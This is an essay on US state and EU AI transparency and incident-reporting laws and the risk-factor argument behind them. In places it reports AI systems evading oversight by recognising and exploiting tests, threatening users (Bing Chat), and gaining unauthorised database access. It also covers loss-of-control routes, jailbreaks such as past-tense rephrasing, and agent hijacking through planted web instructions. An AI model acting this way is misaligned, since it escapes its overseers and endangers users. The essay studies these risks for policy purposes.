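# Transparency and incident-reporting laws based on cross-cutting AI risk factors

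## Risk factors, hazards and the laws in question

AI transparency and incident-reporting laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to publish how they manage severe risks and to report certain incidents to public authorities. California, New York and Illinois enacted such laws in 2025 and 2026. The European Union has comparable rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide variety of tasks. Several leading developers had already made similar, non-binding promises at a series of international AI summits that began in 2023.

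Official assessments of AI risk use the term "cross-cutting risk factors" for conditions, such as unreliable safety testing, that make many different harms more likely. One argument for transparency and incident-reporting laws is based on these factors. The strength of that argument depends partly on which conditions count as cross-cutting risk factors, and the official lists have changed considerably from one edition to the next.

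### Hazards, factors, harms and mitigations

A hazard is a specific way in which AI could cause harm, such as a chatbot coaching a novice through growing a pathogen or an AI agent breaking into a hospital's network. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), part of a government-backed series of assessments chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, similarly defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. It defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Official writers often use "risk" to mean the hazard as well, so "hazard" is the less ambiguous term.

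The interim edition of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) describes risk factors as conditions that raise the likelihood or impact of risks, and distinguishes them from the risks themselves. A risk factor is cross-cutting when it does this for several hazards.

In the pathogen case, the deaths would be the harm and the model's coaching is the hazard. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens is a mitigation, a measure that lowers the probability or severity of harm. If the developer's tests cannot establish whether the model can coach anyone, that is a risk factor, because weak tests can leave the developer just as unsure about hacking. In a similar case in 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because testing before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons (Bengio, Clare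 and colleagues, 2026).

If hazard *i* has probability *p_i* over some period and would do harm of size *s_i*, the expected harm from all hazards is the sum of the products *p_i* × *s_i*. A mitigation aimed at one hazard reduces one term of that sum. A cross-cutting factor is a condition on which many of the *p_i* or *s_i* depend, so changing it changes many terms. As an invented example, suppose there are ten hazards of equal probability and severity. A filter that halves the probability of one hazard removes 5% of the expected harm, while better testing that cuts every probability by a tenth removes 10%. Nobody has reliable real numbers for this calculation. Methods for estimating AI risk quantitatively are immature, and Bengio noted that scientists do not always agree on how likely or severe the risks are.

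Risk factors can be hard to separate from mitigations, because the absence of a mitigation can count as a factor. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper from October 2023, treats missing safety standards as a factor, and a safety standard would be a mitigation. Competitive pressure, by contrast, exists whether or not anyone has tried to address it.

### Frontier models and the compute threshold

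A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability. The UK government defined frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, so its definition changes as the field advances. A statute needs a threshold that a company can check for itself. The three US states set theirs at 10^26 arithmetic operations used to train a model, a measure called training compute.

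Bengio called compute thresholds an unreliable proxy for risk, but acknowledged that compute is easy to measure, relevant to many risks, and known long before any of them materialise. The last two properties suit a law that is not written around a single hazard. The threshold is also high. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the largest training runs probably did not pass 10^26 operations until 2025.

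However, Bengio and colleagues found that improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, and from letting a model use more computing power when it answers. Computing power spent on answering is not training compute, so a model can come close to the frontier in capability and still fall below the training-compute threshold.

### The official lists, 2023 to 2026

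The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, presented the UK paper a week before the Bletchley summit, as Landi (2023), in *What are the benefits and risks of frontier AI?*, reported. It has a section headed "Cross cutting risk factors", which the UK government glossed as technical and societal conditions that could aggravate a number of particular risks. There are six:

- the difficulty of designing safe models for open-ended uses such as free conversation
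- the difficulty of evaluating whether a model is safe
- the difficulty of tracking how people deploy and use models
- the lack of established safety standards
- weak incentives for developers to invest in reducing risk
- the concentration of market power

The paper then covers the hazards under societal harms, misuse and loss of control. The UK government used the terms loosely from the start, writing of "cross-cutting challenges" instead of risk factors on the web page that introduces the paper.

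The May 2024 interim report by Bengio et al. kept the label and lengthened the list to eleven factors. Seven were technical: models have too many uses for developers to test them all; developers understand little about how models work inside; models can act on goals that nobody intended; a faulty model can quickly reach a huge number of users; evaluation methods are immature; developers cannot prevent even overtly harmful behaviour in every circumstance; and some developers are building systems that act with increasing autonomy. The other four were societal: competition for market share, regulation that lags behind the technology, a lack of transparency that makes legal liability hard to determine, and the difficulty of tracking how models are trained and used.

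In January 2025, Bengio and colleagues dropped the heading on cross-cutting risk factors. They kept most of the content but moved it from the chapter on risks to the chapter on managing them, as "general challenges for risk management and policymaking". Six technical challenges replaced the seven technical factors. Unintended goals and harmful behaviour became a single item, and autonomous agents moved from last place to first. The list of societal items still had four entries, but it now included the growth and consolidation of the industry and no longer listed the tracking of models separately. Bengio and colleagues still used the old term in passing, calling the impossibility of recalling a model once its files are public "a risk factor". The February 2026 edition has a section on "technical and institutional challenges", again in the chapter on risk management. The technical challenges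 named in its executive summary are unpredictable new capabilities, poorly understood inner workings and an "evaluation gap". The institutional ones are developers' incentives to keep important information to themselves, and a pace of development that favours speed over caution and leaves institutions little time to build the capacity to govern.

The table shows where each edition puts the conditions that matter most for disclosure laws, along with some that are hard to classify.

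| Condition | October 2023 | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 (contents and summary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable evaluation | Factor | Factor | Challenge | Challenge |
| Poor understanding of model internals | Part of the evaluation factor | Factor | Challenge | Challenge |
| Competitive pressure | Factor | Factor | Challenge | Challenge |
| Developers knowing more than governments | No entry | Part of the liability factor | Challenge | Challenge |
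| Missing standards | Factor | Part of the tracking factor | Part of the liability challenge | No entry |
| Market concentration | Factor | Systemic risk | Systemic risk and challenge | No entry |
| Open model weights | Part of the tracking factor | Part of the rapid-spread factor | Own section among the risks | Own section under risk management |
| Autonomous agents | Described as a capability | Factor | Challenge | Part of reliability risks |

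We can only infer why the label was dropped. In the foreword to the January 2025 edition, Bengio wrote that the experts had restructured the work to make it more relevant to policymakers, partly by highlighting the challenges they face, and the new heading fits that aim. Calling poor understanding of models a risk factor implies that it makes harm more likely or worse, while calling it a challenge for risk management implies only that it makes harm harder to prevent. Most items on the lists fit both descriptions, but the second is easier to defend because it requires no evidence that the condition has ever contributed to an accident.

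None of these documents recommends a disclosure law. The UK paper carries a notice that it is not government policy, and the international editions do not recommend specific policies. Other work, notably the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, made the connection from the factors to legal duties. Critics have also questioned how much weight the series gives to the social conditions. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that looks for the causes of accidents in whole organisations as well as in failed parts. It criticises the January 2025 edition for concentrating on technical remedies even while stressing competitive pressure and the gap between what companies and governments know. The title of the edition's risk management chapter, "Technical approaches to risk management", supports this criticism.

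### Five factors in detail

Developers test models mainly by spot checks, giving a model a set of inputs and examining its outputs. This can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot show that none exists. Bengio reported that such tests often miss hazards, and both overestimate and underestimate capabilities, because test conditions differ from the real world. For example, users found ways around the safety training of OpenAI's model o1 within days of its release. Bengio and colleagues found that it has since become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testing could miss a dangerous ability. Of the five factors, this one has the most direct evidence. It cuts across hazards because a developer that cannot trust its tests for biological risk has little reason to trust its tests for cyberattacks.

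Developers cannot make up for weak testing by inspecting a model to predict what it will do, because nobody writes its behaviour line by line. An automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs fit the training data, and even the people who ran the procedure largely do not understand what those numbers do. Bengio compared the understanding of these systems to that of brains or cells rather than aeroplanes or power plants, and wrote that computer scientists cannot guarantee that a given system will not do a given thing. Interpretability research tries to explain how models work internally, but as of early 2025 its tools could mislead their users or fail basic sanity checks. The summary of the 2026 edition still describes models' inner workings as poorly understood.

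Competitive pressure arises partly because training a leading model costs a great deal while serving one more user costs very little. Bengio cited an estimate of $40 million to train GPT-4, against a few cents to answer a query. In such markets the leader can win most of the customers, so a company has a strong reason to cut testing short if that could put it ahead. Much of the harm would also fall on people other than the developer, a problem the UK government likened to carbon emissions. Governments face similar pressure, since a country can attract AI companies with lax rules. The evidence is indirect and comes from economic theory and studies of other industries, such as early commercial aviation, where some airlines with thin margins skimped on safety procedures. Bengio acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and that the risk of losing users'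 trust gives companies a reason not to release risky models.

Developers also know far more about their models than governments or outside researchers do. Companies share little before release, citing commercial and safety reasons. Unsettled copyright law gives them a further reason not to reveal their training data, and without that data outsiders find a model harder to assess. Bengio observed that companies often withhold the direct access to models, and the information about data and methods, that a rigorous audit needs. Unlike the other factors, secrecy adds to risk by keeping the people who might respond to a danger from learning about it in time, rather than by making the model more dangerous. It also makes fault harder to prove afterwards.

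AI lacks the kind of safety standards used in the nuclear industry. Bengio described regulators who require reactor operators to keep the estimated chance of a radioactive release beyond the plant below one in a million. AI models have no comparable threshold and no accepted way to calculate one. In 2023 the UK government found that standards bodies were still working on standards in many areas, and that governments had little capacity to check models from outside. By January 2025 Bengio was warning that developers deployed models faster than anyone could evaluate their risks. The lack of standards also makes the other risk factors worse. For example, readers may have no way to compare the test results that two developers publish.

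### Hard cases: open weights, autonomy and evasion of control

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and an open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download them. Releasing the weights is a risk factor rather than a hazard, because the release harms nobody by itself but makes harm more likely. Users can strip out the safeguards, retrain the model for a harmful purpose, and run it where no one can monitor them. Bengio pointed out that even a model as large as the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fits on a USB stick, so the developer cannot recall it.

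Open release is therefore an unusual risk factor, because its effect varies from hazard to hazard. Studies found that the open release of image generators such as Stable Diffusion led to a significant increase in sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults. Early studies of chatbots from 2023 found no significant added biological risk compared with an internet search. Openness also lets many more researchers look for flaws, which lowers some risks. The 2025 edition therefore favours asking about marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to what people could already do with closed models or other technology. A list that simply includes "open weights" as a factor doesn't show that openness can raise some risks and lower others.

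Autonomy, the ability to act unsupervised, is also a risk factor. Developers build AI agents, systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision, to reduce human involvement. Bengio argued that this raises the risk of accidents and makes misuse easier to automate. Particular events involving agents are hazards, such as when an attacker hijacks an agent by planting instructions on a web page that it reads.

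Evasion of human control is hard to classify even that way, because it is both a risk in itself and a factor in other risks. All of the official documents class loss of control as a risk. The UK government described two routes to it. People may hand over more and more decisions until they can no longer take them back, or an AI system may work to gain influence, which would require both the disposition to do so and the ability to succeed against countermeasures. The first route makes the second easier, so one part of this risk acts as a factor for another. Researchers have also already observed models recognising tests and exploiting them, which is a way of evading oversight. A dangerous ability in biology or hacking may then go unnoticed, so this evasion acts as a risk factor by making other hazards more likely.

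It seems best to accept that the distinction between risk factors and hazards depends on which point in a chain of causes one considers. A usable test is whether something could do serious harm without any other hazard. By this test, open weights, autonomy in general and a system that merely behaves better when examined are risk factors, while a system that nobody can switch off or correct is arguably a hazard. Legislators have less room for such subtlety, since the US state laws define catastrophic risk by a list of causes, and each item is either on the list or not.

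### The measures and their dates

Illinois became the latest of the three states to legislate when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Most of its obligations apply only to "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual gross revenue (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). Lawyers disagree about how uniform the three statutes are. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), see an emerging patchwork, with Illinois going further than the others by requiring a yearly independent audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three as similar enough to form a de facto national standard. The Illinois dates below also come from this source.

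- **Summit commitments:** voluntary pledges from the summits at Bletchley Park (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and in India (2026), with no date of legal effect.
- **EU rules for general-purpose models:** in application since 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission from 2 August 2026.
- **California's SB 53:** signed in September 2025, in effect since 1 January 2026.
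- **New York's RAISE Act:** signed in December 2025 and later amended, in effect from 1 January 2027.
- **Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act:** in effect from 1 January 2027 for disclosure to the state and whistleblower protection, and from 1 January 2028 for safety frameworks and audits.

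## The argument from shared risk factors to disclosure duties

The argument for disclosure duties has four premises:

1. Many AI hazards share upstream conditions, such as unreliable testing.
2. Developers hold most of the evidence about those conditions.
3. Duties to disclose and report change the conditions, because they alter developers' incentives, reveal dangers earlier and let others learn from one company's failures.
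4. Detailed rules for each hazard would be premature.

It concludes that the first legal duties on frontier developers should be to disclose and to report.

This numbered version is a reconstruction, but most of its parts appear in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report grew out of Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in September 2024. According to the California Assembly's (2025) summary, the bill would have required safeguards and outside audits and banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley for advice on governing such models. Their working group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses and finished the report in June.

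The group took no position on any bill, but legislators soon used its work. An analysis for a California Assembly committee described SB 53 as an attempt to implement the group's recommendations, and the findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) cite the group's work by name.

The link from the official lists of risk factors to the recommendations is harder to establish. Bommasani and colleagues took from the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report its account of the "evidence dilemma", its division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and its judgement of how strong the evidence is for each. They did not use its list of general challenges, which succeeded the earlier lists of cross-cutting risk factors, but they described several of the same conditions in their own words, including secrecy, immature testing and competitive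 pressure. Bommasani belonged to the writing group for that edition, so the two documents do not independently support each other.

### The evidence dilemma

The evidence dilemma is the choice between acting on AI risks before there is good evidence and waiting until it may be too late. In January 2025, Bengio warned that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting could leave society unprepared, or even make mitigation impossible if capabilities jumped suddenly.

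Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warned in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that acting early can entrench ineffective interventions, so the danger is now that a bad rule stays in force. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) restated the dilemma in nearly the same terms in *Trust but Verify*, published in November 2026 by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and added that SB 53 is meant to ease it by generating evidence for later policies. The paper's thirteen authors include Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the 2026 international report.

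That addition is the core of the case for disclosure. The dilemma is worst if governments cannot speed up the arrival of evidence. A duty to publish test results or report accidents could produce that evidence sooner, and would impose a relatively small burden if the feared danger turned out not to exist. Bommasani and colleagues called such measures "evidence-generating" policy, and Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, presented SB 53 as a blueprint for them.

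California legislative staff used the dilemma more simply. One of their analyses of SB 53 quoted Bengio's warning in reply to critics who thought regulation was premature. This is only a partial answer, because the first sentence of the quotation is the critics' own point. The quotation supports SB 53 only if disclosure duties are light enough, and informative enough, to avoid the usual drawbacks of acting early.

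### Many hazards share upstream conditions

The official lists of risk factors described above support this premise in general terms. Single weaknesses that expose people to several hazards at once support it more specifically. Bengio and colleagues cited research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get round a model's safety training, a method that is not specific to toxins or malware. They also reported that filtering training data can stop a model from acquiring knowledge of biological threats and from generating sexual images of children. These two hazards have almost nothing else in common, but both depend on what the developer trained the model on, which is undisclosed.

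Models from different companies also share weaknesses. Bommasani and colleagues pointed to experiments in which "jailbreaks", prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, worked on many models besides the one they were written for. Because a few models now underpin products in healthcare, finance and education, a fault in one model can appear in all three sectors at once.

But harm also depends on where and how people use a model. Bommasani and colleagues made this point themselves, observing that asking whether a knife is safe differs from asking whether it is safe on a playground. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* adds that technical measures are not usually intended to deal with context. If a hospital relies on a chatbot for decisions it was never suited to, better testing by the developer may not help much. Some hazards hardly depend on the shared risk factors. For example, models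 could disrupt the labour market while working exactly as their developers' tests predicted.

The premise is defensible in the weaker form that a substantial part of the risk from several hazards depends on common conditions. This is plausible for misuse and malfunctions, but much less so for systemic effects such as job losses. This limitation matters less for the US state laws than for AI policy in general, because the laws' main duties concern catastrophic risk. But nobody has measured how much of the risk depends on these common conditions.

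### Developers hold most of the evidence

Companies withhold their training data, and they also know what safety problems arose during training and how a model performed on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues added that leading companies use more capable models internally than the ones they sell, so outsiders may be studying the wrong system. Outsiders also cannot do the ordinary scientific check of repeating the work, because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

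Bommasani and colleagues' 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scores 14 major developers on what they make public. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for mitigations and 15% for a model's effects once in use. Companies' terms of service often forbid independent safety research, and in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection for such research.

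In 2023, Microsoft's search assistant, Bing Chat, sometimes turned aggressive and threatened users. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), Microsoft fixed the product but never published an account of the technical and organisational choices behind the behaviour. Other developers might have learned from such an account, but Microsoft had no commercial reason to write one.

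Bommasani and colleagues drew their main historical support from two industries that hid what they knew.

Studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and one from 1954 found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, yet they paid for campaigns that stressed uncertainty. One executive wrote that "doubt is our product". The first US regulation, in 1966, required only a single line on each packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous". Lawsuits eventually forced the companies to release documents, and a 1998 settlement required the four largest manufacturers to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years.

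In 1968, a study commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures and melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's researchers later modeled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues argued that independent assessment could have given governments the evidence to respond earlier.

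These cases are good evidence that companies will hide danger when they have enough to lose, but weaker evidence that outsiders lacked the facts. Academic scientists had linked smoking to cancer before tobacco companies' internal files became public, and independent climate projections agreed with Exxon's. The companies mainly concealed that they privately agreed with their critics. AI developers may have a larger information advantage over outsiders than either industry had, since a university can study smokers but cannot train a frontier model.

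Several commenters on the draft objected that AI companies behave better than these precedents, because they publish safety reports and invite outside testers. Bommasani and colleagues agreed that the motives may differ. Bengio and colleagues have since counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. But when disclosure is voluntary, a company can choose to reveal only what flatters it.

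A more troubling objection is that developers do not have the evidence either. They cannot fully explain their own models, and a company that releases a model's weights may never learn how people use it. Bommasani and colleagues conceded that disclosure can reveal only what developers know, and that developers alone are "simply inadequate" at understanding the technology's risks. The premise therefore holds for training data, internal tests and safety procedures, but not for much of what happens after release. Evidence about that has to come from users, independent researchers and the organisations that deploy models.

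### "Trust but verify"

Governments that depend on companies for evidence can end up relying on their conclusions too. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) discusses "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control over decisions through the volume and technical complexity of what they submit. A disclosure law could make this worse if a small agency receives thousands of pages that only the companies can interpret.

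Bommasani and colleagues responded to this danger with an approach they called "trust but verify". The law recognises developers' expertise and starts from what they publish about their own practices, but someone else can check their claims. The proposals combine publication with evidence from third-party assessors, whistleblowers and reports of harmful events.

Third-party assessors can far outnumber a company's own testers, come from more varied backgrounds and have no commercial stake in the result. But they need access to models and permission to test them. Bommasani and colleagues therefore proposed a "safe harbor", a promise of legal protection for good-faith safety research, like the protection some computer security researchers already have.

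Whistleblowers matter because a company may omit the most important facts from its published documents. Existing protections often cover only reports of lawbreaking. A company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not be breaking any law, so an employee who reports the breach may have no protection. Bommasani and colleagues suggested that legislators consider wider coverage, possibly including contractors, but noted that this would cost companies more to administer.

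How far California has adopted the verification half is open to dispute. The California Governor's Office (2025) quoted a statement that SB 53 "moves us towards" the group's principles. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi and co-authors wrote that the approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims, but that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. These accounts are compatible, because government bodies can have the power to check claims without regularly using it. On balance, SB 53 seems to rely considerably more on trust than on verification.

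### Disclosure and reporting change the conditions

Without a legal duty to document risks, a company has an incentive to protect itself by writing less down. An engineer who emails a supervisor about a design flaw creates evidence that the company knew about it, and an opposing lawyer may later obtain that email. Casper and colleagues quoted published legal advice that, for this reason, warns firms against recording dangers in writing.

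A mandatory risk assessment removes that option. A court or regulator can use the assessment to compare what the company knew with what it did, which makes a known danger harder to ignore. Casper and colleagues called this the "7D effect", for the duty to due diligence from discoverable documentation of dangerous deeds. Bommasani and colleagues expected publicity to work in a similar way. If every developer publishes its practices and outsiders verify them, a company with weak practices attracts scrutiny, so companies may compete to look careful.

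A company can weaken this incentive by writing vaguely or by looking less hard for dangers, since it cannot report what it never found. As one remedy, Casper and colleagues suggest letting courts compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors, which would make an unusually thin assessment look suspicious. They surveyed six countries and the EU in February 2025 and found that none had such a rule.

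Earlier detection depends more on incident reports. Bommasani and colleagues favoured adverse-event reporting, as it is known in medicine, in which companies and users tell an authority about harm or unexpected behaviour. It suits AI because the authority can define a reportable event by its outcome, such as injury or serious financial loss, without predicting the cause. Reports of several minor incidents may then reveal a flaw before it causes a disaster. The group recommended that reporting be compulsory for developers and voluntary for users, with a narrow definition of reportable events at first, because broad criteria in other fields have made important reports hard to find among trivial ones.

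The same fields also provide the main reasons for doubt. Compliance has been low even where reporting is compulsory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. Reviewing reports takes money and staff. The US system for mandatory cyber-incident reports is estimated to cost billions of dollars over ten years. Reporting works best when the people reporting want the problem fixed and do not fear punishment, so NASA keeps the aviation safety reports it collects confidential.

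Disclosure laws aim both to improve companies' behavior and to detect incidents, and these aims are in tension. Companies behave better if others can use their documents against them, but they also report less. A law can reduce this conflict by making safety frameworks public and keeping incident reports within government, but it then loses some of the public pressure that published reports would create.

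Shared learning is the third mechanism. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, a report from one company can protect the others, provided someone passes it on. Bommasani and colleagues gave the example of a model that readily generates sexual images of children. Its developer should know, as should companies that have built products on the model and whoever supplied the training data, which may contain real images of abuse. The paper called infrastructure for routing such warnings "sorely needed". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of points AI researchers agree on, also supports reporting systems to aid research on shared risks. Researchers benefit from having more data, but they are also well placed to know which data they lack.

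All three mechanisms assume that somebody acts on the information. Internet security, the third main case used by Bommasani and colleagues, shows that this assumption can fail. In 1976 an academic article documented 339 computer-related crimes and suggested ways to improve security. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. The courts convicted Morris, but the weaknesses in the network remained, and by 2002 so many businesses and users relied on its design that it was too late to secure its foundations.

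Bommasani and colleagues concluded from this that safety has to come before a design becomes fixed. The case supports acting soon, but it doesn't support disclosure in particular, because experts had already described the weaknesses in print and policymakers still dealt with incidents one at a time. Bommasani and colleagues accepted that disclosure can become "transparency washing", where publication replaces real change. To prevent this, they proposed a concrete plan for who will analyse the information and what decisions it will inform.

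The laws are too new to show whether this premise holds. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged the practical usefulness of the new transparency and incident-reporting frameworks uncertain, and found only limited evidence that AI risk management works in practice. The argument depends on this premise more than on the other three, yet it has the least direct evidence.

### An illustrative calculation

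An example with invented numbers shows how much a reporting duty would have to achieve. Suppose that three hazards would do equal harm and have yearly probabilities of 1%, 0.5% and 0.5%, which add up to 2%. Suppose also that 40% of each probability comes from late detection, meaning cases that people could have prevented if they had noticed the danger sooner. Late detection then contributes 0.8 percentage points of the total.

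A legislature could impose a reporting duty that affects all three hazards, or require a control, such as a filter, that cuts the first hazard by 30%.

| Measure | Calculation | Fall in yearly risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Control that cuts the first hazard by 30% | 1% × 0.30 | 0.3 |
| Duty that cuts late detection by 25% | 2% × 0.40 × 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Duty that cuts late detection by 37.5% | 2% × 0.40 × 0.375 | 0.3 |
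| Duty that changes no behaviour | 2% × 0.40 × 0 | 0 |

At 25% the duty does less good than the control, even though it affects every hazard. It breaks even at 37.5%. In general, the duty matches the control when

*r* = (*c* × *p₁*) / (*L* × *P*),

where *r* is the proportion of late detection that the duty removes, *c* is the proportion of the first hazard that the control removes, *p₁* is that hazard's probability, *L* is the share of risk due to late detection and *P* is the total probability.

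The formula shows what each premise contributes. *P* is large if many hazards share the condition. For example, two more hazards of 0.5% each raise the total to 3%, and a duty that removes a quarter of late detection then does as much good as the control. *L* is large if the condition matters a great deal to each hazard. Neither helps if *r* is zero, as it is when companies file their documents and carry on as before.

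The calculation leaves out cost, and a duty that achieves less may still be the better choice if it is much cheaper. A legislature can also adopt both measures. The control then leaves 1.7%, and if late detection still accounts for 40% of that, the duty removes a further 0.17 points. Unlike the duty, the control requires somebody to have already identified the first hazard and found a measure that works against it.

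### Detailed rules for each hazard would be premature

AI capabilities improve from month to month, while major laws usually take years. A statute that prescribed a particular test for biological risk might therefore be out of date before it took effect. Casper and colleagues used this familiar worry to argue for some kinds of regulation. They distinguished "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do, from "process" (or procedural) rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is procedural. A government needs to know that an ingredient is harmful before it can sensibly ban it, but it can require a label while knowing less, and the label may help people learn more.

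Ignorance is therefore a reason to introduce procedural duties sooner, even though it can justify delaying substantive ones. Casper and colleagues listed 15 measures that do not depend on any particular hazard, including risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. By their count, the United States had fully adopted one of these measures, a government AI institute, at the national level as of February 2025.

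Some sceptics would postpone even these measures. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has argued that governments should keep to existing regulation until they understand what risks AI adds to those of earlier computer systems. Casper and colleagues replied that the rules would produce the evidence, so asking for it before passing them makes it harder to get. They thought a badly drawn rule would do little harm, mostly giving some companies unnecessary paperwork. They conceded that disclosure might lead to stricter regulation later, but saw nothing wrong with that if the evidence persuaded people.

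The reply's logic is convincing, but its claim about cost is less so because it includes no measurements. Still, people who started from rather different positions have reached the same conclusion. Casper and colleagues wrote partly against a 2024 article by seventeen authors who wanted a high standard of evidence for risks before governments adopted "highly committal" policies. Five of the seventeen, including Li and Bommasani, then worked on the California Report, which recommended many of the measures that Casper and colleagues favour.

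The opposite complaint is that disclosure duties are too weak, and the California group's own examples give it some support. Bommasani and colleagues praised pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belt rules for protecting people without ruining an industry, but all three rely on substantive duties. Regulators can refuse to approve a pesticide, a building code sets the maximum height of a stair at 7.5 inches, and US law has required seat belts in new cars since 1968. Seat belts save an estimated 8,900 or more lives a year, and a law that only asked carmakers to publish a seat-belt policy would probably have saved fewer.

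Defenders of disclosure can answer that, in these cases, people knew what worked before the law required it. Volvo introduced the modern belt nine years before the US mandate, and builders refined their codes through long trial and error. No comparable fix exists for a model that might help someone make a pathogen. But this answer applies only to hazards that people still understand poorly. Bommasani and colleagues found clear evidence of harm from scams, sexual images made without consent and violations of privacy, so specific rules on those harms would not be premature.

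The answer also becomes less convincing as evidence accumulates. Bommasani and colleagues found that evidence that models could help novices with biological and chemical weapons grew between the group's draft in March 2025 and its final version in June. By November 2026, Ziosi and co-authors had reported that models had exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to external databases. They described SB 53 as a first step that should not be "the final chapter". If disclosure is meant to generate evidence for better rules, a legislature that receives the evidence but never revisits the rules has lost the main reason for starting with disclosure.

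Even if detailed rules for each hazard are premature, it also does not follow that the first duties should be *only* disclosure and reporting. A legislature could instead impose a general substantive duty, such as the ban in SB 1047 on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, which covered catastrophic harm in general. A defender of disclosure would say that nobody can apply such a standard without knowing how dangerous a model is and what competent testing would have revealed, and that this evidence is missing. That is a good reason to require disclosure alongside a general duty, but a weaker reason to omit the duty, because courts already judge whether companies acted reasonably under uncertainty and will have to do so after an AI accident whether or not a legislature has given them a standard.

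## Voluntary safety commitments made at the AI summits

Before any US state required AI developers to disclose how they manage severe risks, the leading companies had promised governments they would. They made the first promises in Washington in July 2023 and added to them at the summits that followed. Legislators later borrowed from these promises, and the companies' record of keeping them is the closest thing to a test of voluntary disclosure.

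### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

- test models by "red-teaming", in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm
- share information about dangers with governments and with one another
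- protect unreleased model weights from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- report publicly on what models can do, where they fail and how they performed in safety tests
- carry out research on risks to society
- work on problems such as climate change and cancer

The red-teaming promise listed specific hazards, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, but most of the other promises were general. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company could sign it without changing the products it already sold. The September version applied to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

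The White House set up no mechanism for checking whether companies kept these commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and scored all 16 signatories on what each had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every item and agreed on 76%. The whole team settled the rest.

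On average, companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven scored zero. (The paper's results section gives this average as 22.9%, but the individual scores are consistent only with 17%.) All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which also helps to sell the models, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the US government. This pattern fits the worry about selective disclosure.

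These scores measure only published evidence, though, and only the promise on public reporting required companies to publish any. A company that scored zero for security may be keeping its defences secret. The scores also don't show whether the promises changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the difficulty to vague wording, since reasonable people could disagree about what counts as "advancing privacy". They recommended that companies publish an account of what they did about each promise, perhaps six months after making it. Rishi Bommasani, an author of the California Report, also worked on this paper.

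### Bletchley and the Hiroshima code

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* states that the government had encouraged frontier companies to publish their safety policies before the first AI summit, held at Bletchley on 1 and 2 November 2023. A related UK government policy paper listed the practices the government had in mind, including "responsible capability scaling" (a plan for managing risk as models become more capable) and reporting to governments.

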